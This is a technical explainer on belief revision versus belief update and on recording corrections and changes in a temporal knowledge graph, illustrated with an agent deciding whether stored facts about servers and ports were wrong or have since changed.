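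The possible models approach leaves both places open, provided that the designer gives avoiding changes of location priority over avoiding other changes. Without that priority, it allows odd side effects. In another of Winslett's examples, the television is on one duct and a bird cage is on the other, so both ducts are blocked and the room is stuffy. Tyro moves the television to the floor. The approach then allows six outcomes, and in some of them the newspaper or a magazine flies onto the free duct. If everything else stays put, the room stops being stuffy, which is itself a change. If the newspaper lands on the duct, the room stays stuffy. Neither set of changes contains the other, so the approach keeps both outcomes. With priority given to location, only the sensible outcome remains, in which nothing else moves.

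The postulates are even more permissive. Aravanis shows that some operators satisfy all of them and still give revision's bad answer to the book-and-magazine problem. The theorem requires only that each world come first in its own ranking, so a designer may place "A only" closer to "B only" than "both" is. The agent will then conclude that B is empty when it learns that A has been loaded. That ranking suits a job that moves data from B to A, but would lead to data loss if the job had left B alone.

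To fix this, Aravanis adds a postulate that changing a world must not affect the parts of it that are irrelevant to the new information. B's contents are irrelevant to "A holds live data", so they stay as they were. A report of a move would then have to say both that A now holds live data and that B does not.

### When the news contradicts everything the agent thought possible

The server message was consistent with the agent's beliefs, but revision and update can also differ when new information contradicts them. Suppose an agent believes that four switches are either all off or all on, written 0000 or 1111. It then learns that they are set to either 0001 or 0011.

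| Starting world | Switches that differ from 0001 | Switches that differ from 0011 | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1 | 2 | 0001 |
| 1111 | 3 | 2 | 0011 |

If nobody has touched the switches, the news corrects what the agent believed. With Dalal's operator, the agent picks the smallest number in the whole table, which is the 1 for 0001. It drops 0011 and concludes that the third switch is off.

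If somebody has just flipped some switches, the agent considers each row separately. From 0000, the smallest change leads to 0001. From 1111, it leads to 0011, which takes two flips, while 0001 would take three. The agent had no reason to think that the switches were all off rather than all on, so it keeps both outcomes. An agent that revised by mistake would keep only 0001 and conclude that the third switch is off, so it could treat a live circuit as dead.

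Winslett's operator gives the same result as Forbus's here, because going from 1111 to 0011 flips only the first two switches, while going to 0001 flips those two and the third.

### Adding probabilities

An agent may also have a view on how likely each world is. The probabilistic counterpart of revision is *conditioning*. The agent sets the probability of every world in which the news is false to 0, and scales up the others so that they again add up to 1. The counterpart of update is *imaging*, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1976. Each world passes its whole probability to the closest world in which the news is true:

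P_μ(w) = the sum of P(v) over all worlds v whose closest μ-world is w

Suppose the agent gives "A only" a probability of 0.7 and "B only" a probability of 0.3, and then learns that A holds live data.

| Possible world | Before | After conditioning | After imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live data on A only | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Live data on B only | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Live data on both | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Chance that B holds live data | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

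Conditioning discards the 0.3 probability of "B only", while imaging moves it to "both" and so leaves B as likely to hold live data as before. Imaging is correct here if the job loaded data onto A without changing B.

In the switch example, the agent gave 0001 and 0011 a probability of 0, so conditioning on the news would require dividing by zero. Imaging still works. If 0000 had a probability of 0.7 and 1111 had 0.3, the 0.7 moves to 0001 and the 0.3 to 0011. The formula assumes a single closest world, so if several worlds tie, the designer needs a rule for dividing the probability between them.

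Imaging also ignores what the agent might learn about the past from the fact that the change happened. Suppose the operators run the loading job only on servers without live data. Since they ran it on A, B must have held the live data, and the chance that B still holds it is 1. To reach that answer, the agent has to first condition on the fact that the job ran and then image on the job's effect. U8 has the same limitation, because an update keeps successors of every starting world.

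### Two things update cannot do

One consequence of U2 for an agent with a long-lived memory is that update cannot repair contradictory beliefs. A contradictory ψ implies every sentence, including any news μ, so by U2 the news changes nothing. Aravanis and Koutras derive this result and observe that the worlds construction gives the same one, since a contradictory ψ has no worlds to update. Revision does not have this problem, because R3, unlike U3, does not require the old beliefs to be consistent.

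Suppose an agent's memory contains both "B is blank" and "B holds live data", and a job then erases B. A person would say the contradiction no longer matters, because B is now blank either way. An agent that updates its full belief set can't reach that conclusion. Before updating, it has to revise its beliefs or give up one of the two entries.

The second consequence is that beliefs never lapse with time. If μ is trivially true, the agent learns only that time has passed. Its beliefs already imply μ, so by U2 they stay the same. Creignou and colleagues describe this as a preference for inertia over "spontaneous evolution". Inertia is a sensible assumption for data on a disk that nobody has touched, but a poor one for "API X is down", since outages usually end without anyone telling the agent.

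A message confirming that A still holds live data also leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged, whether the last check was an hour or a year ago. An operator that let beliefs weaken with age would violate U2. *A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II* (1994) concludes more generally that this notion of update rests on strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI.

### Operators that break the postulates

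Herzig and Rifi (1999), in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, compared ten update operators and found that the majority violate most of Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates. They argue that all but one of the violated postulates are undesirable. But after also testing how each operator handles general laws about the world, they considered only two of the ten satisfactory.

One of Herzig and Rifi's tests concerns "or". If an agent learns that a change has made "A or B" true, it should not conclude that only one of the two is true. They argue that this is a further reason to reject two of the postulates. The server example shows how both U2 and U5 can cause problems with "or".

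Suppose neither server holds live data. A job then loads some onto A, B or both, but its log doesn't record which. Winslett's operator keeps "A only" and "B only" as possibilities and rules out "both", because "both" changes more facts than necessary. If the agent had learned only that A holds live data, it would sensibly have concluded "A only". U5 requires any world that is possible after the news "A or B", and in which A holds live data, to be possible after the news "A" too. "Both" fails this test because the agent concludes "A only" from the news "A". A designer who wants to keep "both" possible after "A or B" has to give up U5 or accept a worse conclusion from "A", one that also leaves "both" possible.

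U2 can cause more harm. Suppose the agent believes that only A holds live data, and the same job runs. That belief already implies the report that A or B holds live data, so under U2 the agent's beliefs stay the same. It still believes that B is empty and may wipe it, although the job may have just loaded data there.

*The PMA and Relativizing Change for Action Update* addresses the weakness in Winslett's method by exempting certain facts from the requirement of minimal change. If the contents of both servers are exempt, the report "A or B holds live data" leaves open whether only A, only B, or both hold it. The paper's method first removes redundant parts of the report, so that a fact doesn't become exempt merely because the report mentions it.

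Other designers give up a postulate to make update easier to compute. James Delgrande, Yi Jin and Francis Jeffry Pelletier's *compositional update*, which Aravanis and Koutras discuss, splits a report into its component sentences and combines their effects. This can be implemented fairly directly, but two equivalent wordings of a report may lead to different beliefs, which violates U4.

An auditor therefore learns little from knowing only that a memory system violates the update postulates. It matters more which postulate it violates, and whether its answers to reports containing "or" are safe.

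### Is revision a special case of update?

Bonanno (2026), in *The logic of KM belief update …*, expresses the theories of revision and update in terms of the conditionals an agent believes, and proves that in these terms every axiom of update is a theorem of revision. Bonanno concludes that revision is a special case of update and that the two do not differ conceptually.

Even so, an agent cannot use revision and update interchangeably. Revision satisfies the axioms of update, but it also satisfies a stronger one, preservation. Under preservation, if the agent does not disbelieve φ and believes "either φ is false or ψ is true", then it must believe ψ after learning φ. If φ is "A holds live data" and ψ is "B holds none", this axiom lets the agent wipe B. Update requires the agent to conclude ψ only if it already believed φ.

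Bonanno's comparison also concerns a single, consistent belief set. Bonanno treats U8 as part of the interpretation of update rather than as an axiom. But U8 relates the results of updating different belief sets. Rodrigues (2015) explains in *On the Iteration of Katsuno and Mendelzon Update* that an update operator covers all possible belief sets at once, whereas an AGM revision operator covers only the current one.

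Dalal's operator shows the difference between revision and update. When an agent learns that A holds live data, the operator leaves a belief in "A only" unchanged but changes a belief in "B only" to "both". Under U8, an agent unsure whether "A only" or "B only" is true should therefore end up unsure between "A only" and "both", but Dalal's operator leaves it believing "A only".

Bonanno also claims that a stronger version of update, the one with U9, treats surprising news (news that contradicts the agent's beliefs) in the same way as revision. The four-switch example seems to be a counterexample, but a single report is not enough to show this, because a revision operator that ranked 0001 and 0011 equally would also keep both. The difference appears when we compare two possible reports to the agent that believes 0000 or 1111.

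| The switches now read | Closest to 0000 | Closest to 1111 | Update keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0001, 0011 or 0111 | 0001 | 0111 | 0001 or 0111 |
| 0001 or 0011 | 0001 | 0011 | 0001 or 0011 |

No revision operator gives both answers, because revision uses one ranking for the agent's beliefs as a whole. The first answer requires that ranking to put 0011 further away than 0001, and the second requires it to put them at the same distance. Both reports rule out every state the agent thought possible, so revision and update treat surprising news differently.

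The claim rests on a lemma that if R6 holds for agents who consider only one world possible, U8 and U9 together extend it to all agents. The switches example is a counterexample, because Forbus's operator satisfies U8 and U9 but gives the two answers in the table, which violate R6. The main result, that revision satisfies every axiom of update, does not depend on this lemma.

### Changes that could not have happened

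U1 requires an agent that updates to accept every reported change, including impossible ones. In an example that Aravanis and Koutras adapt from Eduardo Fermé and colleagues, a robot is told to move a cup to a table and fill it. The agent considers three situations possible: the cup is on the table, full and intact; on the floor, empty and intact; or on the floor, empty and broken. A broken cup can't hold anything and never becomes whole again.

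An ordinary update by "the cup is on the table and full" can turn the third situation, where the cup is broken, into one where the cup is both broken and full. *Credibility-limited update*, which Fermé and colleagues introduced, prevents this by giving each world w a set C_w of worlds that could credibly follow it. The agent then picks the world in C_w that is closest to w and in which the news is true. If the cup is broken in w, C_w contains no world where the news is true, and three versions of the theory handle this case differently.

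| Method | What becomes of the broken cup |
|---|---|
| Ordinary update | on the table, full and broken |
| Credibility-limited update | the agent drops this possibility |
| Consistent credibility-limited update | still on the floor, empty and broken |
| Selective credibility-limited update | on the table, empty and broken |

Aravanis and Koutras propose the selective version. The agent updates a world with the full news if that news is credible from that world. Otherwise, it uses a weaker sentence that the news implies. In worlds where the cup is broken, it replaces "on the table and full" with "on the table". The agent ends up believing that the cup is on the table, and that it is full if intact and empty if broken.

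Plain credibility-limited update violates U3 because the agent's beliefs become contradictory if the news is not credible from any world the agent considers possible. By U2, no later update can repair them. The consistent version avoids this but violates U1, because the agent may reject the news. The selective version lets the agent accept part of the news, but the designer has to specify which changes are credible and, if several weaker sentences qualify, which one the agent should accept.

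The right version depends on what the agent knows about the outcome. If a camera shows the cup on the table and full, the cup can't have been broken, so the agent should drop that possibility. It then learns something about the past, which ordinary update never allows. If the agent knows only that the robot received the instruction, it has no evidence that the cup was intact. The selective version then gives the best prediction if the robot carries out whatever part of an instruction it can. If the robot instead abandons any instruction it can't complete, a broken cup stays on the floor, as the consistent version predicts.

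## How to tell a mistake from a change

The postulates for revision and update apply only after someone has chosen between the two operations, and most reports don't show which one applies. Suppose an agent has stored an inventory that lists live data on server A and none on server B. A colleague who has just looked at B's disk writes, "B holds live data". Perhaps the person who compiled the inventory swapped the names, so B has held the live data all along and A is empty. Or perhaps a job has since loaded live data onto B, and A still holds its own.

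Both explanations imply the same thing about B, so the agent can accept the report without choosing between them. But they imply different things about A. If the agent wrongly assumes a mistake, it may wipe the live data on A. If it wrongly assumes a change, it may delete a backup because it believes A holds a second copy.

### Clues in the wording

Sometimes the wording of new information shows whether to revise or update. *Formalization of belief change and stories in AI* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, 2026) gives a variant of the book-and-magazine case in which a box holds either an apple or a banana, but not both. An agent told that there is no apple in the box should revise its beliefs, and an agent told that the apple thief has been there should update them.

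The remark about the thief is ambiguous. If the speaker means that the thief took an apple, the box must have held an apple rather than the banana, and it is now empty. Update, however, would still leave it possible that the box holds the banana.

Lang argues from a case of this kind in *Belief Update Revisited*. An agent believes that either Alice or Bob is in the office, but not both, and then sees Bob walk out. Bob's leaving is plainly a change in the world, but if the agent updates by "Bob is not in the office", it no longer knows whether Alice is there, because U8 makes it keep the world with only Alice in the office. A person would reason that Bob could walk out only if he had been in, so Alice was not in and still isn't.

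Lang concludes that the input to an update is the intended effect of an action, "make this true", rather than an observation. The agent can predict the action's result but gets no feedback from it. Lang compares this to sending out a robot with orders to bring about some state of affairs, whatever it finds on arrival, and never hearing from it again.

The Katsuno-Mendelzon postulates fit only some actions. Lang proves that an action corresponds to an update satisfying them exactly when it is possible in every state and doing it a second time would change nothing. Switching a light off meets both conditions, but toggling the switch does not, because a second toggle undoes the first.

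Most actions also tell the agent something. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, separate an action's physical effects from its effects on the agent's knowledge. An agent that deletes a file and reads no output can only predict that the file is gone. An agent that flips a switch and sees that the light stays off learns that the bulb is broken or the power is out. The agent should therefore update by the physical effect and then revise by what it observes. With probabilities, this procedure is known as filtering:

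b′(s′) ∝ p(o | s′, a) × Σₛ b(s) p(s′ | s, a)

Here b(s) is the probability the agent gave to state s before action a, and b′(s′) is the probability it gives to state s′ after taking the action and observing o. The sum is the update, which gives the probability that the action leads to s′. The factor in front of it is the revision, which gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely. The sign ∝ means that the agent then rescales the results to add up to 1.

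The order is reversed for Bob, as it was for the loading job that operators run only on servers without live data. The agent first revises its earlier beliefs to include the fact that Bob was in, then updates them to reflect his departure, and concludes that the office is empty. An agent therefore often needs both revision and update to handle a report of an event.

### Putting a date on every belief

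If an agent attaches a time to every belief, as Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed, it doesn't have to choose between revision and update for each report. It can use revision even in a changing world. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* (Friedman and Halpern, 1999) points out that revision only needs sentences whose truth doesn't change, and a dated sentence meets that condition.

In Lang's example, an agent believes on Monday that Alice heads the computer science lab and Bob heads the mathematics lab. On Tuesday it learns that one of them has resigned, and on Wednesday that Charles now heads the mathematics lab. If the agent dates these beliefs, expects heads of labs to stay in their posts, and assumes no more changes than the reports require, it concludes that Bob resigned on Tuesday and that Alice still heads her lab. An agent that instead updated its beliefs on each report in turn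 would not know whether Alice still heads her lab.

This kind of reasoning is called *belief extrapolation*, after Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang's *Belief extrapolation (or how to reason about observations and unpredicted change)* (2011). *Reasoning about unpredicted change and explicit time* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang, 2024) describes a version with probabilities. The agent first assumes that every fact persists from one observation to the next. If the observations conflict, it drops only as many of these assumptions as it must. Each dropped assumption corresponds to a *surprise*, a change that happened at an unknown moment within a known interval.

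In their example, two cats live in a house. Somebody sees Albert asleep indoors at 6:00 and Bart asleep indoors at 6:15. At 6:20 a cat that could be either one is walking in the garden. Either Albert left in the last twenty minutes, or Bart left in the last five. The agent ignores the possibility that both left, because one departure is enough to explain the sighting. If the cats are equally likely to go out in any given minute, the odds are 4 to 1 that the cat is Albert, since he has had four times as long to leave. If Bart is four times as likely as Albert to go out in any given minute, the odds are even.

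An agent can use extrapolation to work out what changed and roughly when, but not to distinguish a change from a mistake, because Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang assume that every observation is true. If the inventory and the colleague are both right, somebody must have loaded data onto B. Revision without dates instead assumes that the facts can't change, so the inventory must be wrong. An agent that always uses one of these methods has therefore chosen between a change and a mistake before it sees any report.

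### What the agent assumes about histories

Friedman and Halpern make these assumptions explicit. They use possible histories instead of possible worlds, where each history is a complete account of what happens from start to finish. The agent begins with a ranking of histories by plausibility. It conditions this ranking on each observation, as one would condition a probability distribution, by discarding every history that doesn't fit. It then believes whatever is true in the most plausible histories left.

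They prove that revision and update both work this way and differ only in the initial ranking. For revision, no fact changes its truth value within a history, and any two sets of histories are comparable. For update, facts may change in any way. The agent compares two histories at the first point where they differ and prefers the one with the smaller change there, however large its later changes are.

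This ranking favors histories in which unusual events happen as late as possible, which can lead to odd conclusions. In one of Friedman and Halpern's examples, a woman parks her car outside her house with a full tank and goes indoors. Later she comes out, finds the car where she left it, and then notices that the tank is no longer full. The obvious explanation may be that her husband borrowed the car while she was inside. But an agent that updates concludes that the fuel vanished after she came out, because that history stays normal for longer.

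Friedman and Halpern concede that this result is partly an artifact of their model, because Katsuno and Mendelzon's theory doesn't describe sequences of changes. They argue that their model is the most straightforward way to extend the theory to sequences. A memory system makes the same error if it dates every change to when the news arrived.

Friedman and Halpern also prove that an agent's correct beliefs stay correct after an update if each report contains enough information about what has just changed. A report contains enough if no other world that fits it is closer to the old state than the true one is. They consider this condition plausible for databases but less so for AI. The sight of the parked car did not contain enough information, because it gave no hint that anybody had driven the car.

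With other initial rankings, a surprising report can be evidence that an old record was wrong in some cases and that the world has changed in others. The agent then doesn't have to choose between revision and update, but its designer has to rank the possible histories, and even a system with two states has infinitely many. To simplify this, designers often assume that the chance of moving from one state to another doesn't depend on when or how the system reached the first. They then need only a ranking of the possible starting states and a likelihood for each kind of change.

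### Ranking explanations

In *Generalized Update*, Boutilier (1995) had already shown how to build such a ranking. In his example, a warehouse agent believes that it is snowing on Route 1 and expects its trucks to be late. One truck arrives on time. Its arrival changes the world, but it is also evidence about the weather. If a wrong forecast is more plausible than a driver speeding through snow, the agent should stop believing that it is snowing and expect the other trucks to be on time too.

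To handle such cases, the agent looks for the best explanation of what it observes. An explanation consists of a starting state, an event and an outcome of that event. Each has a rank, where 0 means fully plausible and higher numbers mean less plausible, and the rank of the explanation is the sum:

rank of explanation = rank of start + rank of event at that start + rank of outcome

The agent believes whatever is true at the end of the lowest-ranked explanations.

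Boutilier illustrates this with a woman who believes she left her book on the patio (rank 0) but might have left it indoors (rank 1). Rain has rank 1 and the sprinkler rank 2. If she sees only that the grass is wet, the best explanation is rain, so she concludes the book is wet. Suppose she instead learns that the grass is wet but the book is dry. Rain would have soaked a book on the patio, but the sprinkler wouldn't have reached it.

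| Explanation | Rank of start | Rank of event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book on the patio, sprinkler on | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Book indoors, rain | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Book indoors, sprinkler on | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The two best explanations tie, so she no longer knows where the book is. If the sprinkler had rank 3, she would conclude that she had left the book indoors all along.

Revision and update are both special cases of Boutilier's method. If no event can change the world, every surprise must come from a mistaken starting belief, and the method satisfies the revision postulates. If every starting state is either fully plausible or impossible, the agent has no ranking of the possible states to guide a correction, and the method reduces to update. The general method also lets beliefs lapse, which violates update postulate U2. For example, if the most plausible event in the next hour is the end of an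 outage, the agent stops believing "API X is down" without receiving new information.

The method still depends on good estimates of what tends to happen. In another of Boutilier's examples, an agent dips litmus paper into a beaker that it believes to contain an acid or a base, and the paper turns green instead of red or blue. Either the test failed or the beaker contains something else. The agent concludes whichever of these its designer ranked as less surprising. Boutilier leaves open how an agent could revise those rankings. *Changing Beliefs about Domain Dynamics in the Situation Calculus*, by Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, addresses that problem with a logic in which experience changes an agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions and the results of its sensing.

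Ranks also handle elapsed time badly. Boutilier gives each resulting state the rank of its best explanation and does not add up all the explanations that lead to it. If a change on any given day has rank 1, a change sometime in the last thirty days also has rank 1, even though it had thirty chances to happen. The agent therefore needs probabilities for old records.

### A calculation

Suppose that the error rate for inventory entries when recorded is e = 2%, that B's status has a probability c = 0.5% of changing each day, and that the inventory was taken n days ago. The colleague's report is reliable, and the colleague was equally likely to send it whether the inventory was wrong or B had changed.

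If the entry was a mistake, it was wrong at the start and B has stayed the same since. If the world has changed, the entry was right and B's status has changed at least once. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang give the formula for the chance of at least one change in n steps, 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ. The two explanations therefore have these probabilities before the report arrives:

mistake: e × (1 − c)ⁿ

change: (1 − e) × (1 − (1 − c)ⁿ)

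| Days since the inventory | Mistake | Change | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0199 | 0.0049 | about 4 to 1 for a mistake |
| 4 | 0.0196 | 0.0195 | about even |
| 7 | 0.0193 | 0.0338 | about 7 to 4 for a change |
| 30 | 0.0172 | 0.1368 | about 8 to 1 for a change |

When a colleague contradicts a stored entry, they are probably correcting a mistake if the entry was recorded that day, and probably reporting a change if it was recorded a month ago. The two explanations are equally likely when the chance that the fact has changed since it was recorded equals the chance that the record was wrong. In this example, that happens after four days. It would take three weeks if a language model had extracted the entries from conversations and got 10% of them wrong.

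The 8 to 1 figure assumes that if the inventory was wrong, B's true status could also have changed during the thirty days. If it could not, the probability of a mistake stays at the full 2% and the odds in favor of a change fall to about 7 to 1.

These odds don't yet justify wiping anything. After one day, the agent has good reason to suspect a mistake, which would mean A is empty. But there is still a 20% chance that B changed and A holds live data.

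Further evidence can reverse the odds. Suppose a deployment log records 95% of the jobs that load data, and the agent finds no such job in it. Any change must then have come from a job among the 5% that the log misses. The probability of a change after thirty days falls from 0.1368 to 0.0068, and a mistake becomes the more likely explanation by about 5 to 2.

How a report reached the agent can also be evidence. Friedman and Halpern note that theories of revision and update treat an observation as carrying no information beyond its content. In their example, a hiker in Nepal who sees on television that it is raining in Boston also learns something about television in Nepal. If the colleague inspects disks only after a migration, the inspection itself is evidence of a change, so the report is more likely if the world has changed than if the agent was wrong all along.

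The colleague could also be wrong. If 1% of such reports are false, then one day after the inventory there is a 28% chance that the new report is wrong and B is still empty. After thirty days the chance is only 5%, because B is much more likely to have changed by then. An agent should therefore be slower to accept a report that contradicts a fresh record than one that contradicts an old record.

The formula also works only for a fact that is equally likely to change at any time. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang mention an alarm clock that rings every morning at about seven and a bus that comes every fifteen minutes. For facts that follow a schedule like these, such as whether a nightly backup is running, the agent should consult the timetable. Rates can also depend on the direction of the change, since a ringing bell usually stops sooner than a silent one starts. Finally, a fact that changes twice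 is back where it began. At 0.5% a day this hardly matters, because after thirty days the chance that B's status differs is 13% and the chance that it changed at least once is 14%. For a fact that changes every few hours, the formula would be badly wrong.

### When the agent has acted in the meantime

An agent often acts between storing a belief and discovering that it was false. Suppose an agent believes that servers A and B are both empty. It overwrites A with a copy of B, then finds live data on A.

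A is now a copy of B, so if A holds live data, B must hold it too. But the agent reaches the wrong conclusion whether it revises or updates its present belief by "A holds live data". Dalal's revision operator, which changes as few facts as possible, gives "A only", and so does Forbus's update operator. Either way, the agent believes that B is empty and may wipe it.

*Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (Hunter and Delgrande, 2011) avoids this error by correcting the starting belief. The agent finds the two starting states that could have led to live data on A after the copy, "B only" and "both". It revises its original belief, "neither", to the closer of these, "B only". Then it replays the copy and concludes that both servers now hold live data.

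| Method | Belief about the start | Belief about the present | Could the copy have led to this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the present belief | neither | A only | no |
| Revise the starting belief and replay the copy | B only | both | yes |

In symbols, with κ for the starting belief, a for the action, o for the observation and pre(o, a) for the starting states from which a leads to o, the final belief is:

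(κ ∗ pre(o, a)) ⋄ a

In another litmus test, described by Hunter and Delgrande, an agent dips what it takes to be litmus paper into a beaker, and the paper stays white. If the agent revises only its present belief, it may believe that it is holding white litmus paper, although litmus paper would have turned red or blue. If it instead revises its starting belief, it concludes that the paper was never litmus paper and that it still doesn't know what is in the beaker.

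One proposal sets several conditions for any method that combines actions with observations. The agent's final beliefs must be a possible result of its actions, and "A only" breaks this condition. If some of the states that the agent predicted fit the observation, it should keep exactly those states. The simpler method therefore works as long as nothing contradicts the prediction. If no starting state could have led to the observation, the agent should reject the observation. When several observations can't all be true, it should drop the least reliable ones.

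Filtering alone doesn't solve the problem. An agent that gave "B only" and "both" a probability of 0 at the start can't recover them, because the formula multiplies by that 0. *A Stochastic Belief Change Framework* raises the related objection that the standard models that use filtering lack a theory of how to revise beliefs when information arrives. Hunter and Delgrande likewise argue that adding a revision operator to a theory of action isn't enough. But they credit one earlier approach, presented by Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues in *Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, with properly taking the history of actions into account.

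To replay its actions, an agent needs a log of them and a copy of what it believed before it took them. A memory that stores only the latest value for each server contains neither.

The method assumes that actions always work as described and that nobody else changes anything. Hunter and Delgrande acknowledge that a hidden outside event could also explain a false belief, but set that case aside. In the server example, someone might have loaded data onto A after the copy. If the agent finds the data an hour after copying, and the rates from the calculation apply, the chance of such a change is about 0.02%, against a 2% chance that the record of B was wrong. The odds are therefore nearly 100 to 1 that B held live data from the start. After a month, an outside change would be the more likely explanation.

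The copy may also have failed, in which case A may have held the live data all along and the agent has learned nothing about B. Hunter and Delgrande (2015), in *Belief Change with Uncertain Action Histories*, do not assume that the agent knows what has happened. Their agent ranks both actions and states by plausibility at each point in time.

### A procedure for deciding

An agent that receives a report contradicting a stored belief should check the dates first, because they can show whether the belief was wrong or has become outdated. Suppose an inventory found no live data on B. "B held live data on the day of the inventory" is a correction, whatever has happened since. "A job loaded live data onto B last night" is a change report if the inventory is older than that. Only a report about the present, such as "B holds live data", leaves both explanations open, so the agent has to weigh less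 decisive clues.

| Clue | Suggests a mistake | Suggests a change |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "never", "misread", "wrong server" | "no longer", "moved", "since last night" |
| Source | somebody who has checked the original evidence | somebody who carried out the change, or the log of a job |
| Possible causes | a thorough log shows no relevant event | a log shows an event that would explain the difference |
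| Age and rate of change | recent record of a fact that rarely changes | old record of a fact that often changes |

The word "now" is weak evidence that something has changed. Lang distinguishes seeing Bob leave his office from seeing that he is now out of it. Someone who writes "B now holds live data" may have watched the data arrive or may only have looked at the disk a minute ago.

If the agent has acted on the servers since it made the record, it should first work out what the report implies about their state before those actions. It can then weigh these clues to judge whether its starting belief was wrong or something else has happened since.

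When the clues conflict or are missing, the agent can calculate the odds of a mistake versus a change from the record's error rate and the fact's rate of change. A designer can estimate the error rate by checking a sample of entries against their sources, and the rate of change by counting how often similar facts changed in the past.

If the two explanations call for different actions and neither is likely enough to act on, the agent should ask somebody. How likely an explanation needs to be depends on how much harm a wrong action would do and how much effort checking would take. To tell the explanations apart, the agent can ask whether B held live data on the day of the inventory, look for a backup or log from that day, or inspect A, which is empty under only one of the explanations. Checking B's disk again wouldn't help, because both explanations imply that B holds live data now.

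If nobody can answer, or if nothing yet depends on the answer, the agent should record the conflict as unresolved. It accepts that B holds live data now, keeps the inventory entry as a claim about the day of the inventory, and treats A's contents as unknown. It should not wipe A or rely on it as a second copy. It also shouldn't update just to be cautious, because an update would leave it certain that A still holds live data. If a backup from the day of the inventory later shows that B was empty, the agent can reclassify the report as news of a change.

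## How to record corrections and changes in a temporal knowledge graph

Suppose an agent has stored "the service runs on port 8000" and learns that the port is 8080. If it overwrites the number, it will use the right port, but nobody will be able to tell whether 8000 was ever right. An engineer investigating why a connection failed three weeks ago needs to know that, and so does an auditor looking for every action the agent took because of a false belief.

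### Facts with two clocks

A *knowledge graph* stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (the service, runs on port, 8000). The subjects and objects are the graph's nodes, and the relations are the edges that connect them. A *temporal* knowledge graph adds dates to the edges. To distinguish corrections from changes, the graph must record two periods for each fact. *Valid time* is the period during which the fact holds in the world. *Transaction time*, which some papers call system time, is the period during which the agent's memory holds the record as a current belief.

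The time when a fact was true and the time when the agent's memory recorded it can be far apart. *Time and Space* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph taken in 2023 and imported into an agent's memory in 2024. It also points out that the two times are used to answer different questions. Whether a user knew about a trip before paying for it depends on when the memory recorded the trip. Whether the user still planned to travel on 27 January depends on the period for which the plan held.

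*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) traces the distinction between valid time and transaction time to a database taxonomy that Richard Snodgrass and Ilsoo Ahn published in 1985. A database that keeps only transaction time can show what it used to contain, but it can't record that 8000 was the right port until the middle of March. If it keeps only valid time, it can record that, but after a correction it no longer shows why the agent had used the wrong port. The SQL:2011 standard supports both. Users set the valid-time dates and the database sets the transaction-time dates, so users can't backdate when a record was entered.

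A question about the past therefore needs a date on each clock. Ziming Wang (2026), in *TOKI*, writes such a query as

asof(M, t_v, t_s)

It returns the records in memory M whose valid time contains t_v and whose transaction time contains t_s. These records are what the memory held at t_s about the world at t_v. Each period includes its start and excludes its end. If one port's period ends on 15 March and the next port's begins that day, only the second period covers that day.

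### The port, recorded as a change and as a correction

On 1 March the agent records that the service runs on port 8000. On 20 March it learns that the port is 8080. In the tables below, "true from" and "true until" mark the start and end of valid time, and "entered" and "withdrawn" mark the start and end of transaction time.

Suppose the operators moved the service from port 8000 to port 8080 on 15 March, and the agent learned of it on 20 March. The agent has to end the valid time of port 8000 on 15 March. To do this, it withdraws the original record and enters a copy with that end date, because editing the original would hide what the memory contained before 20 March.

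| Port | True from | True until | Entered | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8000 | 1 March | open | 1 March | 20 March |
| 8000 | 1 March | 15 March | 20 March | – |
| 8080 | 15 March | open | 20 March | – |

Now suppose the service has used port 8080 since 1 March, but the agent recorded a different port because it misread a configuration file. The agent withdraws that record and enters port 8080 as valid from 1 March.

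| Port | True from | True until | Entered | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8000 | 1 March | open | 1 March | 20 March |
| 8080 | 1 March | open | 20 March | – |

Both histories give the same current port and preserve what the memory used to contain, but they differ on what was true in the past.

| Question | After a change | After a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Which port does the service use now? | 8080 | 8080 |
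| Which port did it use on 10 March, as far as the agent now knows? | 8000 | 8080 |
| Which port did the memory give on 10 March for that day? | 8000 | 8000 |
| Which port did the memory give on 18 March for that day? | 8000 | 8000 |
| When was the memory wrong? | 15 to 20 March | 1 to 20 March |

The last answer comes from comparing what the memory gave for each day at the time with what it gives for that day now. If a connection to port 8000 failed on 10 March, a mistake in the agent's memory would explain the failure, but if the port was correct that day and changed later, the engineer has to look for another cause. The auditor also has more to check after a mistake, because every action since 1 March that relied on port 8000 is suspect.

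Many systems take a shortcut and write the end date into the original record. After the move, that record would show port 8000 as true from 1 to 15 March. A query for which port the memory held on 18 March as the current one would then find nothing, even though the agent was still using port 8000, because that port's valid time had ended and the record for port 8080 didn't exist yet. The shortcut is harmless only if the agent learns of each change as soon as it happens.

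Cheng and colleagues note that reports can also arrive long after the period they describe. Suppose that on 25 March, after recording the move, the agent finds an old log showing that engineers ran the service on port 9000 from 5 to 8 March as a test. The agent withdraws the record that covers 1 to 15 March and replaces it with three shorter ones.

| Port | True from | True until | Entered | Withdrawn |
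|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8000 | 1 March | 15 March | 20 March | 25 March |
| 8000 | 1 March | 5 March | 25 March | – |
| 9000 | 5 March | 8 March | 25 March | – |
| 8000 | 8 March | 15 March | 25 March | – |

The current port is still 8080, but a memory that always prefers its newest entry would now return 9000. Although the log describes two changes in the world, it is a correction to the memory, because the record was already wrong about those three days when the agent entered it on 20 March.

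If the agent can't tell whether it has learned of a change or a mistake, it can record the port as 8080 from 20 March, mark port 8000 as disputed for the period before that, and replace the disputed record once it knows more. Cheng and colleagues propose that a system ask the user about facts that can't both be true instead of silently overwriting one, but they have not yet built this part of their design.

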